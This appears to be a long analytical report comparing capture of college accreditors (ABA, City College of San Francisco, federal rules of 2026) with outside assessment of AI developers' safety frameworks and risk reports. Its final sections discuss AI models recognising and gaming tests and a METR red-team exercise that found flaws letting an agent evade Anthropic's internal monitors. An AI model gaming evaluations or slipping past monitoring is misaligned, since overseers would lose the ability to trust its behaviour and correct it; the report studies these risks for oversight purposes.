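ACICS served the colleges that funded it by holding them to low standards. The Justice Department accused the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, of setting excessive requirements that benefited the professors who ran the accreditation process. When another accreditor tried to end the accreditation of City College of San Francisco, a large public college, the city sued the accreditor. More recently, state and federal officials have begun to reshape accreditation to suit their own aims.

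### Law professors and the standards for law schools

The American Bar Association (ABA), a national association of lawyers, has accredited law schools since 1921. By the 1990s, more than 40 states generally required bar exam applicants to have graduated from an ABA-approved school. In June 1995 the Justice Department sued the ABA under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. The department alleged that people with a direct interest in the results had captured the accreditation process.

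The Department of Justice's *United States v. American Bar Association* (1995) sets out the government's case. About 90 percent of the members of the ABA section in charge of accreditation were legal educators, partly because many schools paid their professors' dues. Legal educators held every seat on the committee that reviewed the standards, most seats on the committee that applied them, and nearly every place on the visiting teams. The consultant who ran the process day to day, a former dean, had been in the job for more than 20 years.

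One standard required each school to pay its faculty salaries comparable to those at other approved schools. The ABA collected detailed salary figures every year, and the staff of the school under inspection often chose the comparison schools. They could pick more prestigious schools or ones in expensive cities.

A rule like this can push salaries up even if teaching stays the same. Suppose three schools pay their professors an average of $80,000, $90,000 and $100,000, and reviewers expect each school to match the average of the other two. The first school raises its pay to $95,000. The second must then match the average of $95,000 and $100,000, so it raises its pay to $97,500, and the first school is behind again. The third school doesn't cut pay, so the other two keep raising theirs toward $100,000.

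Other standards affected professors' workloads. The ABA limited teaching to eight hours a week, or ten if a professor repeated a course, and counted 50 minutes as an hour. It sometimes required paid sabbaticals. It presumed that a school with 20 or fewer students per faculty member met the standards and that one with 30 or more did not. For this ratio, it counted only full-time, tenure-track professors. A school with 600 students, 20 such professors and 15 other teachers would have had a ratio of 30 to 1 under this method, compared with about 17 to 1 if all 35 teachers were counted.

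The government also alleged that the ABA kept out cheaper competitors by refusing to accredit for-profit schools and by barring ABA-accredited schools from giving credit for courses at law schools accredited only by a state. ABA-accredited schools could sometimes give credit for courses taken abroad, however.

The ABA settled without a trial and admitted nothing, so no court tested these allegations. The Justice Department called only some of the practices plainly anticompetitive, including the rules on salaries. It accepted that class sizes, teaching loads and buildings can matter to education. But the ABA had not measured actual class sizes, which would have shown whether its ratio was helping students. In 1994 it also cited more than a third of its schools for inadequate facilities, even though nearly all of them had built or substantially renovated since 1973.

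The settlement, which a court entered in June 1996 for ten years, changed both the rules and the people who applied them:

- The ABA could no longer set requirements for pay, collect salary data or use such data in accreditation.
- It had to consider for-profit schools and let its members accept some credits from state-accredited ones.
- Deans and professors could hold at most half the seats on the governing council and the two main committees, and members faced term limits.
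- Each visiting team had to include, where feasible, a university administrator from outside the law school and a practicing lawyer, judge or member of the public.
- The ABA had to seek public comment on its interpretations of the standards as well as on the standards themselves.

The Justice Department had concluded that removing individual rules would have no lasting effect if the same people kept writing them. It left the disputed standards, such as those on teaching loads, to a commission the ABA had already set up, but kept the right to challenge the results in court.

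The Washington Times (2006) reported that the department returned to court over the ABA's compliance in June 2006, near the end of the ten-year court order. If the department was right, the order had not made the ABA follow every term.

### The attempt to close City College of San Francisco

The Accrediting Commission for Community and Junior Colleges (ACCJC) found that it had less power than its rules suggested. It accredits two-year colleges in California, Hawaii and the Pacific islands, and at the time it had nine paid staff and many volunteers. One of its largest members was City College of San Francisco, a public college with about 83,400 students in 2011.

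ACCJC had worried about the college's finances for years. Its reviewers warned in 2006 about reserves, personnel costs and retiree health benefits, but still found that the college met the standards. The commission then asked for repeated follow-up reports without declaring that the college had failed any standard. Meanwhile, the Education Department was pressing ACCJC to be firmer. In January 2008 ACCJC told its members that the department had faulted it for not fully enforcing the two-year limit on correcting deficiencies.

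The next full review, in 2012, went badly. Salaries and benefits took more than 92 percent of the college's unrestricted general spending, and state auditors soon found it had only three days of cash in reserve. The visiting team recommended probation, but the commission imposed a harsher sanction, an order to show cause. A second team visited in 2013 and was impressed by the college's response but still found many standards unmet. That June the commission voted 15 to 1 to end the college's accreditation in July 2014.

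Dennis Herrera, the city attorney, sued under a state law against unfair business practices. In January 2014 Judge Curtis Karnow barred ACCJC from carrying out its decision until the case was over. He issued his tentative ruling a year later, after a trial. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Citing ACCJC's 'significant unlawful practices,' court gives City College new accreditation option* (2015) reproduces the ruling, in which Karnow found four violations but thought only two called for a remedy.

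| Violation | Karnow's response |
|---|---|
| From 2007 to 2010, ACCJC had weak safeguards against conflicts of interest in choosing commissioners | No remedy, because nobody had shown that a commissioner had a conflict |
| The 2013 visiting team had only one academic | No remedy, because the college's main problems were financial and administrative |
| ACCJC gave the college no written report identifying every deficiency | ACCJC must explain the evidence for its findings in writing |
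| The commission found ten standards unmet that its own team had judged met, and gave the college no chance to reply | The college may reply, and the commission must then reconsider |

Karnow rejected several other complaints. The husband of ACCJC's president had served on the 2012 team. Education Department officials thought this could look like a conflict of interest, but Karnow found too little evidence that the public would see it that way. Herrera also argued that six similar colleges had kept their accreditation, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City College wins reprieve, as court enjoins ACCJC from terminating accreditation*. Karnow said a court lacked the expertise to judge whether the colleges were alike.

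He also refused to cancel the decision. All sides agreed that the college had not fully met the standards in 2013, and the law leaves accreditation to accreditors. The final injunction fell "far short" of the fresh start Herrera wanted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge orders accreditor to redo portion of San Francisco college review* (2015). The commission voted in August 2015 to uphold its decision, CBS News reports.

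But by then the decision no longer threatened the college with immediate closure. In June 2014 ACCJC had created a "restoration status", which gave a college facing termination two more years to meet every standard. City College received this status in January 2015. Two years later, ACCJC accredited it for a full seven-year term, as the Associated Press (2017) reported.

### Who paid for the threat

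City College kept its accreditation throughout, but it lost many of its students. Inside Higher Ed reports that enrollment fell by 12 percent in 2012 and reached a low of 58,242 in 2016, about 30 percent below 2011. Burnett estimated a fall of about 9 percent for community colleges on probation. City College received a more severe sanction and far more publicity, so a larger effect is plausible. But San Francisco was also becoming too expensive for many of the people who usually enrolled at the college, so the sanction may not explain the whole decline.

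City College would normally have lost state money as it lost students, but California passed a law in 2012 that kept its funding at the level its earlier enrollment would have earned. According to Inside Higher Ed, this cost the state $100 million over three years, for a college with an annual budget of about $200 million. San Francisco's voters added a property tax worth about $15 million a year. Taxpayers therefore bore much of the cost of the sanction, which weakens it as a deterrent because the leaders of a large public college may reasonably expect a similar rescue.

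The college's finances also improved. By 2016 it had $36 million in reserves and had met a state agency's benchmarks for sound financial policy. The threat of closure may have helped its leaders make unpopular decisions. But extra public money accounts for much of the recovery, and a college trustee told KQED that ACCJC's approach had made the problems harder to fix. ACCJC's president, Barbara Beno, said the college had been in financial trouble before the sanction, and the state's auditors confirmed this.

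The dispute also hurt ACCJC, which survived but had risked losing many of its members by trying to expel one college. California's community college board voted 14 to 0 to replace its accreditation model, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City College*, and in 2016 the board began planning to leave ACCJC.

City College is an extreme case because of its size. A small private college would probably not have had a city attorney to sue for it or a state legislature to replace its income. Accreditors may therefore find it easiest to withdraw accreditation from colleges with little political support, even if those colleges are not the worst. Karnow's ruling suggests that better procedure could help. ACCJC could have avoided the most serious violations by sending the college the ten extra findings and delaying its decision by one meeting to allow a response, though it would still have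 faced the political reaction.

### Federal reviewers working from old files

ACCJC was under pressure from the Education Department because the department decides which accreditors to recognize. Ithaka S+R's *Beyond Standards* draws on interviews with 11 people about the recognition process: seven current or former leaders of accrediting agencies, two former members of the advisory committee NACIQI, and two department staff. No sitting NACIQI member agreed to an interview.

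An accreditor submits its application two years before NACIQI discusses it. One agency president described a document of several thousand pages that took a year to produce, and another called the file "immediately outdated". Department staff write a first analysis, and the accreditor has at least 180 days to respond. NACIQI then receives the final analysis as little as 30 days before its meeting. If a new U.S. president has taken office in the meantime, the regulations may have changed too, and accreditors told the researchers that this left them unsure what evidence they needed.

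Members of NACIQI can't call an accreditor to ask for newer figures because federal rules require advisory committees' communications to be public. Accreditors also can't submit new documents at the meeting. The presidents of accrediting agencies therefore watch the committee question other accreditors and try to guess what it will ask them. When members began criticizing how accreditors handled complaints about colleges, several agencies revised or clarified their procedures before their own turn came.

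That was the only clear example of influence in the interviews. The presidents said they revised their standards on their own schedules and for their own reasons. They also said the federal dashboards of student outcomes had little effect on their decisions. One asked what a graduation rate of 22 percent means if you don't know who the students are or how many attend part-time. A former NACIQI member recalled that people joined the committee hoping to improve quality across the country and found they couldn't.

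Accreditors have a reason to call the reviews they undergo slow and pointless, just as colleges do. The sample was also small, and participants helped recruit one another. But the long lead time is documented, and the former committee members shared some of the frustration.

Ithaka S+R recommends exempting NACIQI from the restrictions on communication and making its meetings more cooperative, though it acknowledges that this would weaken the committee's oversight. That drawback deserves more weight than Ithaka S+R gives it. Private conversations would get newer information to the committee, but they would also let accreditors lobby it out of public view. The public hearing on ACICS is one reason we know so much about what went wrong there.

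### An accreditor founded by state universities

For decades, federal review was burdensome but had little effect on what accreditors asked of colleges. Governments have recently tried two ways of gaining more control, one of which is to set up a new accreditor.

Six public university systems in the South, including those of Florida, Georgia and North Carolina, founded the Commission for Public Higher Education (CPHE) in 2025. Its *Business Plan* (2025) calls it the first accreditor of its kind. By December, CPHE had finished its standards and chosen the first ten universities to evaluate, according to CHEA's *Under Trump, Accreditation Oversight Committee Produces Some Smoke, but No Fire*. CPHE needs a record of this work to seek federal recognition.

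McLean (2026), in *State lawmakers eye accreditation policy changes as new agency forms*, reports that Florida and the Trump administration have funded CPHE, and that a growing number of Republican-controlled states have considered measures to let their public colleges move to it. The Education Department also awarded nearly $15 million in grants to support new accreditors and colleges that want to switch.

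There is a reasonable case for an accreditor that specializes in public universities. These universities have similar finances and duties, and the accreditor's reviewers would know what to look for. A state also has good reasons to want its universities to succeed, since it pays for much of what they do.

CPHE's independence is a concern. State university systems appoint most of the people who oversee it, according to McLean. A state's leaders could therefore influence both the university under review and the people reviewing it. Member colleges also run the older accreditors, but those colleges have many different owners, and no single official can give orders to most of them. If a legislature interfered in hiring at a public university, an accreditor ought to object, but one that depends on the same state's money and appointees would find that hard.

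### The federal rule of October 2026

The other way to gain control is to change what the federal government requires of every accreditor. In 2025 President Trump ordered an overhaul of accreditation. A negotiating committee agreed on draft regulations in May 2026, according to the American Council on Education's *Negotiators Pass Draft Rules to Overhaul College Accreditation* (2026). The Education Department published a proposal in August and released the final rule on October 29, 2026, with what it called "no substantive changes". The rule takes effect on July 1, 2027.

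Under the main provisions of the final accreditation rule, accreditors must consider each college's policies and practices on academic freedom and intellectual diversity, which broadly means room for a range of viewpoints. They may not enforce "illegal diversity, equity, and inclusion requirements", as the administration defines them (Spitalniak, 2026, *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul*).

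The rule also makes it easier for new accreditors to gain recognition. Until now, an agency had to be active for at least two years before it could apply. Under the rule, it can instead meet alternative criteria, such as having standards, operating procedures, and at least one application from a college or program. An agency could therefore seek recognition before completing any reviews.

The department says the rule will turn accreditors' attention toward student success. But the department still can't impose a minimum graduation rate, because the law bans federal standards for student achievement, and only Congress could lift that ban.

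A draft in the Department of Education's *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization (AIM) Negotiated Rulemaking* (2026) shows that the negotiations also covered the regulation on changing accreditors. Whatever the procedure for switching, a college needs another recognized accreditor to accept it. If accreditors can gain recognition more easily, colleges will likely have more of them to choose from, and weak colleges may pick the most lenient one.

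Supporters see the rule as a way to break up a protected industry. Nicholas Kent, the under secretary who renewed WSCUC's recognition, said that accreditors had acted as a "cartel" and that the rule would bring more competition and transparency (Blake, 2026, *Trump Finalizes Accreditation Overhaul, Raising Concerns of Politicized Oversight*). Tim Walberg, the Republican chair of the House education committee, said accreditors should focus on whether students graduate and find good jobs, not push ideological agendas. The old two-year requirement also made it hard for a new accreditor to build the record it needed, because few colleges have a reason to join one that can't give their students access to federal aid.

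Critics think the rule politicizes decisions about which colleges receive federal aid. Mike Gavin, who leads a nonprofit that opposes government overreach in higher education, warned that the administration would use it to control colleges and limit diversity of thought. Dozens of higher education groups had argued that the proposal could undermine peer review, lower the bar for new accreditors and intrude on colleges' independence. The department answered these comments and more than 7,000 others in a little over a month. The White House budget office took eight days to review the rule and accepted no meetings about it.

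The effect of a duty to "consider" intellectual diversity depends on how it is enforced. It could mean adding a paragraph to each team report, or it could mean sanctioning colleges whose faculty lean too far one way. The department will judge whether accreditors have done enough. If it withdraws an accreditor's recognition, that accreditor's colleges have at most 18 months to find another or lose federal aid, so accreditors may go further than the text requires. Ithaka S+R quotes the Higher Education Act as barring the department from "promulgating any regulations with respect to the standards of an accrediting agency", and a court may have to decide whether the new requirement fits within that limit.

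The administration has also changed NACIQI, the committee that advises on recognition. Education Secretary Linda McMahon appointed six new members in 2025 (CHEA, 2025). This was an ordinary use of her power, since the secretary fills six of the 18 seats and congressional leaders of both parties fill the rest. More unusually, the department then removed a member who had voted against the new chair, according to a news report that CHEA's *Colleges, Accreditation and the Future of Higher Education* (2026) summarizes. Members who expect to lose their seats over a vote are less likely to give independent advice.

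### Capture by members, a profession or a government

| Who gains control | Example | Means of control | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | ACICS | Fees and seats on the commission | Leniency toward existing members |
| A profession | The ABA, as the Justice Department alleged | Seats on committees and visiting teams | Costly requirements for pay, staffing and workload |
| A government | The 2026 rule, as its critics see it | Recognition, funding and appointments | Standards that follow officials' priorities and change with elections |

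The evidence of capture is strongest for ACICS, which left records of what it approved and what its colleges had done. The case against the ABA is detailed but comes from one side of a lawsuit. The federal rule has not yet taken effect, so the evidence of capture by the government is limited to the rule's text and the department's conduct so far. A government has a better claim than a trade group to set priorities for public money, because voters can remove it. Government influence becomes capture when officials use accreditation to reward allies or punish opponents, regardless of the quality of the education.

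Capture by a profession is the form of capture easiest to mistake for rigor. At one point in 1994, 56 percent of ABA-approved law schools were under continuing review, which would have impressed anyone who judged accreditors by how often they found fault. A more useful test would have been who gained from each requirement and whether anyone had checked that it helped students.

A remedy for one kind of capture can make another worse. The ABA settlement weakened the profession's control by limiting law professors to half the seats, but if a government chooses the other half, it gains influence over the reviewer. Spreading appointments among several bodies, as Congress did with NACIQI, makes it harder for any one of them to take control. This protection is incomplete because the committee only advises and a department official decides.

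People who assess AI developers could face a professional conflict of interest. The specialists who know enough to write standards for safety testing often work for organizations that sell or perform such tests. They might sincerely recommend that a developer commission more outside evaluations, hire more safety researchers and give evaluators more time. Any of these could be good advice, but each would also create work for their own field. A standards body could reduce the conflict by including people with no stake in that work and by checking whether each required test has ever changed a developer's decision.

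## What AI developers' own documents reveal

AI developers have no accreditor, so outsiders assessing them usually start with what the companies publish. Researchers have scored these documents, much as a reviewer might grade a college's self-study without visiting the campus. In a few cases, a developer has also let an outside evaluator read an unredacted risk report and publish an opinion of it.

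### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, assessed the safety frameworks of twelve companies. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, how it decides what level of risk is acceptable, what safeguards it plans, and who makes and checks its decisions. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths.

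Scores range from 0 percent, when a company doesn't address the subject, to 100 percent, when its treatment is exemplary. A firm commitment ("we will") scores higher than a tentative one ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the first scoring, two others checked it for consistency, and the team published its reasoning for all 780 scores.

| Company | Overall | Internal audit | External audit |
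|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 25% |

The other four companies, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic and Naver, scored between 10 and 18 percent overall. The median was 18 percent. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. But a framework combining the best provision any company had written for each criterion would score 54 percent, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their peers.

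Internal auditors work for a company but report directly to its board. They are standard in listed companies and banks, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). Seven of the twelve AI companies scored zero for internal audit. The twelve did somewhat better on external audit. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, promised a yearly outside audit of its compliance. Anthropic promised a similar audit with a narrower scope. OpenAI promised outside checks of its security and safeguards but did not promise an audit of whether it follows its framework.

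These scores all measure promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can earn marks for setting a danger threshold even if it is too high to catch anything, or for promising an audit even if the company then hires an unqualified auditor. They also suggest that companies behind the frontier may publish ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42 may be an example. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. An accreditor would have a similar conflict of interest if it graded a self-study it had helped a college write.

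### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators. The evidence came from public documents, news reports, test results and a questionnaire that five of the companies returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and each expert chose how to weight the indicators.

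Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company did better than a D+ in existential safety, which concerns preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

Both studies rank the five companies they have in common in nearly the same order. Only Meta and Google DeepMind swap places, and Stelling and colleagues scored them one point apart. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute took its safety framework indicators, and some of the evidence, from SaferAI.

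A company can get a better grade than its competitors for its safety documents but a worse one for its results. Meta received a C- for its safety framework but a D- for current harms, an area that includes safety benchmarks, privacy, reported incidents and military use. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had published no framework, received a D- for frameworks and a C- for current harms.

Some indicators give a company credit for paperwork, such as signing voluntary codes, endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and filling in the institute's own questionnaire. Experts also raised the framework grades of companies that had signed safety commitments but had no framework. Signing makes a company easier to hold to account later, but it reduces no risk unless the company acts on what it signed. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify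 what companies tell it and often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little.

### "Procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes"

Critics of college accreditation complain that reviewers check process instead of results. Anthropic wrote the same limit into its own policy, which promised a third-party compliance review about once a year but restricted it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a risk report on time and sent it to the board, but would not assess whether the report's finding of low risk was correct.

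Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025. The same restriction appears in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026. The clause doesn't require Anthropic to publish the reviewer's findings. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, lists a newer capture from October 21 in its *Provision record* (2026), so the wording may have changed since.

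The rest of the policy has changed more than the clause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this unconditional commitment in February 2026, so a compliance reviewer has fewer fixed limits to check. For example, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals but describes them as "not hard commitments".

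Anthropic also added an outside review that covers substance. The reviewer receives the risk report with almost nothing removed and judges whether it contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether the public redactions are justified. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish criticism as long as they reveal nothing confidential. That is an advance, because all twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored zero for committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

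However, this review is mandatory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic itself concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't assess the report's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from Anthropic's board, can also demand a review. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust gained this power in April 2026 but did not use it for the August 2026 risk report. He thought it should do so next time.

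### What METR accepted and disputed

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. The first was a 2025 pilot, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

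In 2026 METR reviewed two reports that covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and was much more critical of one than the other.

The verdict on sabotage was milder. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though METR wanted more analysis in some places. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR assessed versions from February 11 and March 3, and expected Anthropic to bring the public version into line with the later one (METR, 2026).

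METR judged the section on automated research more harshly. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR (2026) kept this judgment in an updated review, which it expected to cover the changes Anthropic was making to the public text.

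METR found Anthropic's reasoning about automated research inadequate. This exposes a weakness in Anthropic's rule on mandatory review, because whether an outsider must review a report depends on Anthropic's own judgment of how far its models can automate AI research. METR did not show that the model was dangerous, since Anthropic's conclusion could still be true even though its argument was inadequate.

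The reviews are good evidence that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still publish an unwelcome verdict, but weaker evidence about what the company may have left out. METR read confidential material, but Anthropic supplied it, and the evaluators judged Anthropic's argument more than they built their own. They could, therefore, more easily tell whether a conclusion followed from the evidence than whether the evidence was complete. SACSCOC had the same problem at Chapel Hill in 2013. An evaluator with access to internal systems can look for omissions directly.

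### Whether promises predict conduct

Nobody has systematically tested whether framework scores predict conduct, that is, whether companies with high scores keep more of their promises than companies with low ones. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone provides assurance that developers comply with their frameworks. But in a few cases, we can compare a promise with what the company did next.

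The simplest promise companies made around the 2024 Seoul AI summit was to publish a framework. By the time of the SaferAI study, twelve had done so and six had not, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

Anthropic, which had the highest score, kept a more demanding promise. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it said it would write a sabotage report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists lapses from the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days late, some tests did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for.

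Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then rewrote the policy to allow six months between rounds of testing instead of three. The longer interval may well produce better tests, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the lapses. Still, a college that misses a deadline set by its accreditor can't extend it on its own.

xAI's lapse was more serious. It had committed to sharing the results of its safety evaluations, but in July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which companies usually report them. In a draft of its framework, xAI had also set specific danger thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded them in tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, omitted those thresholds.

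xAI's overall score of 16 percent fits this record. Its score for public disclosure of risks does not. On that criterion Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75 percent, as high as any company, because its framework clearly describes the risks it covers. The score was therefore least accurate on the very subject where xAI's conduct had been worst.

The AI Safety Index found a similar gap in whistleblowing. Its experts considered Meta's written policy reasonable, but they lowered Meta's grade because the company had enforced an agreement that stopped a person from criticizing it. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies, though some of that evidence consists of allegations. The institute graded policies and records separately, which kept it from rewarding companies for good policies they ignored.

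A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first.

| Company | Earlier commitment | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | Delay as needed if it is clearly ahead, or if all close competitors have strong safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Its case that a model is safe "will be updated" as tests and threats change | The case "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
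| Google DeepMind | A danger threshold of AI speeding up AI research to, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate | No figure given |
| xAI | To notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases | "May notify" |

Anthropic's earlier commitment comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and Meta have also weakened their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

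Anthropic's defense is that one company can't make the industry safe by stopping alone. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument, and Anthropic published its reasoning at length. But if every company makes its restraint depend on its competitors, each can wait for the others indefinitely. The argument also doesn't justify vaguer wording about when to update a safety case or call the police.

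These cases are too few to show how well the scores predict conduct. They are also a biased sample, because we know about Anthropic's lapses largely from Anthropic, and a less candid company would appear to have fewer. In a fair test, researchers who had not seen the scores would check each promise in the twelve frameworks that has a date or a measurable result to see whether the company kept it. They would also need to count weakened promises, because otherwise a company could get a perfect record by promising less each year.

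### Counting incidents

Critics of college accreditors can point to graduation rates. For AI developers, the most obvious outcome standard is a limit on harmful incidents, but the worst incidents are too rare for a count to reveal much about a developer's safety. Suppose one company has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.1 percent chance. The first is ten times as dangerous, but it has about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 99 percent for the second. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower the odds that a company was the more dangerous one by only about 9 percent, about as little as a satisfactory self-study did in the earlier example.

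Smaller incidents are common enough to count. The AI Safety Index considers incidents such as lawsuits over suicides and harm to children from chatbots. But many of these cases rest on allegations that no court has decided, and a company with a billion users will have more of them than one with a million, even if its product is safer. A regulator could divide the count by the number of users, but it would still depend on how hard people look. A company that searches its own records for harm will find more than one that doesn't, so a strict limit on reported incidents would penalize companies for searching.

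It is also unclear whether small incidents predict large ones. A company that is careless about children's safety may be careless about biological weapons too, but the two risks involve different teams and safeguards.

### Measuring failure rates

Evaluators don't have to wait for harm. They can test how often a model fails, for example by measuring the share of dangerous requests it answers. But if a model refuses all of 1,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Over a million such requests, that would be up to 3,000 dangerous answers. Attackers also don't choose requests at random, and once they find one that works, they can repeat and share it.

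The choice of test also matters. One of the Index's experts called passing the standard safety benchmarks "basic functionality", and several noted that companies with good scores had still released products that did serious harm.

A more basic problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real tasks, but recognizes 80 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. Evaluators would measure a failure rate of 0.4 percent, a fifth of the true rate. If the next version behaved no better in real use but recognized 95 percent of tests, the measured rate would fall to 0.1 percent, and the company could report a fourfold improvement.

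This resembles the fall in hospital deaths during inspection weeks, except that hospital staff knew when the inspectors were there, while a model has to infer that it is being tested. Evaluators can make tests more realistic or look for misbehavior in a sample of records of real use. The second method is harder to game, but it requires access to private data, and reviewers may overlook misconduct that a capable model has tried to hide.

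### Testing safeguards

Models are only one layer of protection. Companies also use filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and they can hire skilled attackers to try to get past the filters. A standard could then require, for example, that the filters withstand a minimum number of hours of attack by such a team.

Anthropic has set itself a goal of this kind. It wants its own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. An outside reviewer could check whether it had succeeded by comparing what the two groups found. But how demanding the goal is depends on how skilled the bounty participants are. If the company paid small bounties, strong attackers might not take part, and its own testers would easily outperform those who did.

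Results also go out of date quickly. Gomez and colleagues note that filters miss some dangerous requests and become less reliable as attackers invent new methods. They put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so a company tested once a year might release three new models before the next test. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they propose that findings expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. College accreditors, by contrast, grant accreditation for up to ten years. A filter test also doesn't show whether a thief could steal the model and run it without the filter.

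### Timing repairs

A fourth measure is how long a company takes to fix a flaw after someone reports it. Its advantage over the others is that flaws are common and each report has a date. It also measures something the company controls. Anthropic's early plans for its safeguards included rapid patching of newly discovered attacks, so a reviewer could ask how quickly the company had patched them.

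A single average repair time would be easy to game. A company that receives 100 reports might fix 90 trivial flaws in one day each and five serious ones in 60 days each, and never fix the other five serious ones. Its average repair time would be about four days, because the average excludes unfixed flaws. The company could also block the exact wording of an attack and close the report, even though a slight variation still worked. Or it could narrow its bug bounty so that fewer people reported difficult problems.

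A reviewer could prevent most of this by sorting flaws by severity, counting open ones by age, and having a second team retry a random sample of the attacks that the company says it has fixed. Like the backchecks in Gujarat, these retests would check the fixes themselves rather than the company's documents. They wouldn't cover flaws that nobody has found or that nobody yet knows how to fix.

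## On-site reviews of AI developers

An evaluator working on-site at an AI company can test the systems described in the company's risk report and question the people who built them. METR first tried this at Anthropic in March 2026.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic uses AI agents in its own work, and automated monitors check what they do. Its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 described many of its safeguards for them. In an exercise that METR (2026) arranged with Anthropic, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of these safeguards to find ways a misbehaving agent could escape notice. Anthropic gave him substantial access to internal systems, and its staff answered questions and gave feedback.

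Rein found several flaws, new to Anthropic, that would let an agent avoid or fool the monitors. He suspected that the system contained at least 5 to 20 basic flaws that agents could exploit if they knew enough about it. Many were easy to guess, but many others were not obvious without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure that an outside tester would lack.

The AI models of the time were much worse attackers than Rein. He gave them 16 good and 16 bad ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls and asked them to tell the good from the bad. The best model was right 59 percent of the time, little better than guessing, while a human specialist scored about 90 percent on a sample of 12. According to a later progress report by METR (2026), the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming. But Rein warned that much of his confidence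 in the monitoring depended on the models not knowing how it worked. That protection could disappear with a more capable or better-informed model.

He concluded that the monitors would very likely catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but were much less likely to catch any particular attack. For example, monitors with a 20 percent chance of catching each attack would have an 89 percent chance of catching at least one of ten attacks, but would miss eight on average.

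METR gave Anthropic a 26-page report and showed a redacted version to some of its own staff. In March, METR published a short notice saying that none of the flaws severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report. It published more detail in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic fixed one flaw within 24 hours and had patched others by the time of the March notice, but METR didn't say how many remained.

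### The break-in at Hugging Face

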